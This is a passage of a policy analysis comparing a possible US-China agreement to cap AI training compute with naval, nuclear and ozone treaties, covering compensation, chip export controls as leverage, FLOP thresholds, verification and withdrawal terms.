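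The choice of negotiators also shows what each government thinks the talks are for. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai note that an earlier round under Joe Biden was largely an exchange between diplomats and scientists, whereas trade negotiators now coordinate the talks. The analysts expect the dialogue to lean towards export controls and the rules for AI models. Trade negotiators are better suited to bargaining over chips than to working out how dangerous a model is.

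### What could compensate a state for a smaller share

A freeze would leave China with fewer accelerators than the United States for as long as it lasted. It would also hurt countries that make chips, and countries that planned to build data centres but had not yet started. Any of them might ask for compensation.

Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. They offer little to the United States, although they admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They defend these losses by arguing that racing towards superintelligence would be worse, which can persuade only a government that already shares their fears.

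Access to infrastructure could mean renting out computing power. Suppose a country has one million accelerators and expected to have three million, and that 60 per cent of the extra two million would have done civilian work. Other members could do that work in their own data centres. At $2 for each accelerator-hour, the service would be worth:

1,200,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $21 billion a year

That is nearly five times what the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund approved in its first 35 years. The actual figure would probably be higher, because scarcity would raise the price. The supplier would also have to turn away its own customers. And the recipient would depend on a service that its rival could switch off, as North Korea depended on fuel oil shipments that stopped in 2002.

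Members could hand over chips instead. The fur seal treaty compensated states with a share of the limited good, the skins, which worked because Canada and Japan wanted skins rather than a bigger sealing fleet. But a state that receives chips can use them to train dangerous models. Under a cap on the world's total, a transfer would leave the total unchanged but narrow the gap between the giver and the receiver, which a leading state usually tries to prevent.

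The United States already sells some chips to China, though not in exchange for restraint. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because they wanted to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, offering more H200s would be a weak inducement, and China would probably ask for newer chips.

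Market access is the payment closest to what the negotiators already discuss. The two governments have set up a Board of Trade to agree tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's goods. Even a cut of 20 percentage points would save each country's importers only $6 billion a year. The list covers only goods that neither side considers sensitive, and nobody has publicly linked the cuts to AI limits.

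China is meanwhile offering other countries AI without a limit. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, according to Asia Times. The open-source network that Xi proposed in New Delhi was also aimed at developing economies. A country that can download a capable model for free has less reason to join a cap in return for rationed access to someone else's data centre. But if China joined the cap, it could bring its partners with it, much as its entry into the ozone treaty made it harder for others to stay out.

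### Chips as a penalty

The ozone treaty's members threatened outsiders with the loss of their markets. For AI the obvious threat is to withhold chips, because American companies design most of the advanced ones and a few firms in allied countries make them. In one respect this would be a stronger threat than the ozone trade bans, because it would also help to enforce the limit. A country that lost its market for refrigerators could still make CFCs, but a country without accelerators would find it hard to train the models that the treaty was meant to prevent.

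The present chip controls work differently from the ozone bans:

| | Ozone trade bans | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces them | Any state outside the treaty | China and certain other states, whatever they promise about AI |
| How a state escapes them | By joining or by proving that it obeys the limits | No route that depends on accepting an AI limit |
| Who imposes them | All members | The United States, with help from allies |
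| What they encourage outsiders to develop | Chemicals that spare the ozone layer | Their own accelerators |
| Power to retaliate | Little | Large, through China's critical minerals |

The second row matters most. A penalty changes behaviour only if the other side can avoid it by complying. Chinese companies cannot get the newest American chips by training smaller models, so the export controls give them no reason to train smaller ones.

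Goldstein and Salib propose to turn the controls into a bargaining tool. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development, which they call "pacing", if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. The United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to win a mutual deal. The threat would work by making China's prospects without a deal worse. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 15:

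| After two years | United States | China | China's share of the American total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze now | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| No deal: American stock triples each year, Chinese stock quadruples | 900 | 240 | 27% |
| No deal, throttled: American stock triples, Chinese stock doubles | 900 | 60 | 7% |

In this example, China would refuse a freeze if it expected to grow faster than the United States and might accept one if it expected its growth to be throttled. Harding made a similar threat in 1922, and Japan probably did better under the treaty than it would have in a race.

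A freeze on existing stocks would still leave China second, which Goldstein and Salib say it will not accept. A cap on the size of training runs would fit their argument better, because the same number could apply to both countries. SALT II's equal totals addressed a similar complaint from Henry Jackson in the 1970s. The burden of such a cap would fall mainly on the United States, which would lose the advantage its larger stock of chips gives it.

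China could also answer a threat with one of its own. The United States is trying to reduce its dependence on China for rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. Trump started a trade war in 2025 but backed down after Chinese retaliation that GZERO Media calls "massive – and effective". The two sides agreed a truce, which comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027. China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to lapse in late November, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. Barrett's warning that harsh penalties could start a trade war applies here too, since the United States gave way in the 2025 one.

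The United States is trying to weaken China's position. It leads a group of allies called Pax Silica, whose members declared in November that they would protect sensitive AI technology from theft and illegal transfer and share information on weak points in their supply chains, Business Today reports. If the group finds other sources of rare earths, a threat to withhold chips will become more believable. But China is also developing its own chips, though Bessent thinks it is "probably many years behind". The threat weakens as Chinese chipmakers improve, and carrying it out gives them more customers.

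Chinese companies have also weakened this leverage by obtaining smuggled chips and renting chips in other countries. The November rule limits renting and requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. GZERO Media attributes the timing to public anger over espionage allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. If that is right, Washington tightened controls for domestic reasons and asked China for nothing in return. It could still offer to loosen the rule as part of a deal, but a Congress eager for stricter controls would make that difficult.

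Huang had argued the opposite, that selling chips to China would make it dependent on American technology. A dependent buyer would have more to lose from a later cut-off. GZERO Media doubts Huang's argument, because China already depends on American chips and is investing heavily in its own anyway.

### Draft treaties and their precedents

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global cap on the computation used to train a model. The proposal from Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, is more detailed. They count computation in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a training run performs:

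| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit in their proposed agreement. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. Other states could join the Council later, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so that the Council can act quickly. South Korea and Taiwan might therefore have no vote at the start, whereas the ozone treaty has given developing countries an equal say since 1990.

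Intelligence agencies and police would first have to find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, tip-offs from whistleblowers and surprise inspections. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The previous section's figure for the H100 shows what a hidden group of that size could do. If the chips run at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, they perform:

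16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

Sixteen H100s would reach the approval rule's threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ in about two years. A cheat with 16 chips could therefore easily evade the approval rule but not the ban. A cheat who linked 100 such groups could reach the ban's threshold in a week, so inspectors would have to find the groups before anyone connected them. The American rule of November 2026 applies only to data centres with the computing power of about 758 H100s or more, so Scher and colleagues would need to detect groups of chips about 47 times smaller.

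If algorithms improve at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-R1 after 16 months. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban some research into algorithms and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. The naval, missile and ozone freezes did not restrict research. The closest precedent is the 1972 ABM treaty, which banned the development and testing of some kinds of missile defence, such as space-based systems. The United States and the Soviet Union later argued over what counted as development.

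The website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, has a similar draft article, which sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. Developers would report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to a new agency, which could halt it if monitoring showed worrying abilities. The developer could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days. Two-thirds of the executive council could exempt areas such as medical technology or self-driving cars, much as the ozone treaty's members exempt essential uses.

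The site's commentary cites several older treaties, and Finke draws on others:

| Precedent | What a drafter can borrow | Where the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaty of 1922 | A list naming each ship to be scrapped | A list can name data centres, but there are millions of chips and owners can move them |
| START I | A numerical ceiling on warheads | Inspectors could count missiles and warheads, but a finished model does not show how much computation went into it |
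| Test ban of 1963 | A ban on an activity, not an object | Other countries could detect the banned tests from abroad |
| ABM treaty and Non-Proliferation Treaty | A right to leave after "extraordinary events" | Members have disputed whether a withdrawal was valid |

The test ban is the closest parallel to a limit on training runs, because nuclear tests and training runs are both events. It also shows how much verification matters. The United States and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a threshold much like a FLOP limit. That treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had settled how to measure the explosions. No instrument abroad can measure a training run,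 so a FLOP limit would depend even more on access to the site.

Finke examines how such an agreement should end. None of the eight treaties he looked at, which include the three main cases, defines what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave early. For AI, he recommends that the limits last for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising them. A simple expiry date would be easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to build.

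States could still leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about four months, so the remaining members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. The period is longer than the three months in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but shorter than the six in the ABM treaty, and shorter than 72 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The naval treaty required two years' notice, but a battleship took longer than that to build, so Finke's period is longer relative to construction time. It would become too short if builders got faster.

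In Finke's main scenario, members cannot shut down one another's data centres, and they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Other researchers have proposed that members hold cryptographic keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any member could stop a violator. The older treaties had nothing like this. The nearest equivalent was a threat to retaliate, which a government had to decide to carry out.

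### The objection that AI has no tonnage

*AI Dialogue with China*, written by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, a week before a summit between Trump and Xi, welcomes talks but advises against signing anything. It argues that the number of parameters in a model, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and that nobody can tell a research programme that obeys a treaty from one that does not. "There is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain", it concludes, so a treaty would bind an honest party while a cheat gained an advantage.

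R Street's evidence is that Japan left the naval limits and that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly built one of the largest such programmes in history.

Advocates of monitoring chips reply that parameters are the wrong thing to count. Scher and colleagues point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that leading developers need thousands of them, and that few companies can make them. Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of a navy's strength. It reflected a battleship's steel and guns but not whether aircraft would make the ship obsolete, yet the three largest navies kept to the freeze on new battleships until 1936. A chip limit could likewise slow an arms race without measuring capability exactly.

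The Biological Weapons Convention is a good example of cheating but a weaker one of how a monitored treaty would fail, because it provided for no inspections. Most governments in 1972 thought that inspections would not work or were not worth the trouble. The United States had given up its biological weapons three years earlier, so it gave up little by obeying the ban. A chip treaty that relied on promises could be abused in the same way, but Scher and colleagues want continuous access to the chips. That answers R Street's objection only if each country would let the other's inspectors into its largest data centres, which also hold commercial and military secrets. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security suggests that this permission would be hard to get.

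R Street has a stronger argument about algorithms. A freeze on chips would make a secret improvement in software more valuable, and a small team can write software without buying anything or using much electricity. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods of development could weaken their scheme, and say it would have to cover the whole world. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China paused together, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

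R Street supports a crisis hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow, which it says was valuable because it kept rivals in touch, not because it produced arms treaties. But Washington and Moscow agreed to both the hotline and the test ban in the summer of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 does not commit either side to report how many chips it has. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their full agreement in stages. Governments could jointly count the chips in a few large data centres before agreeing to any limit, which would require each to give up some secrecy but no computing power.
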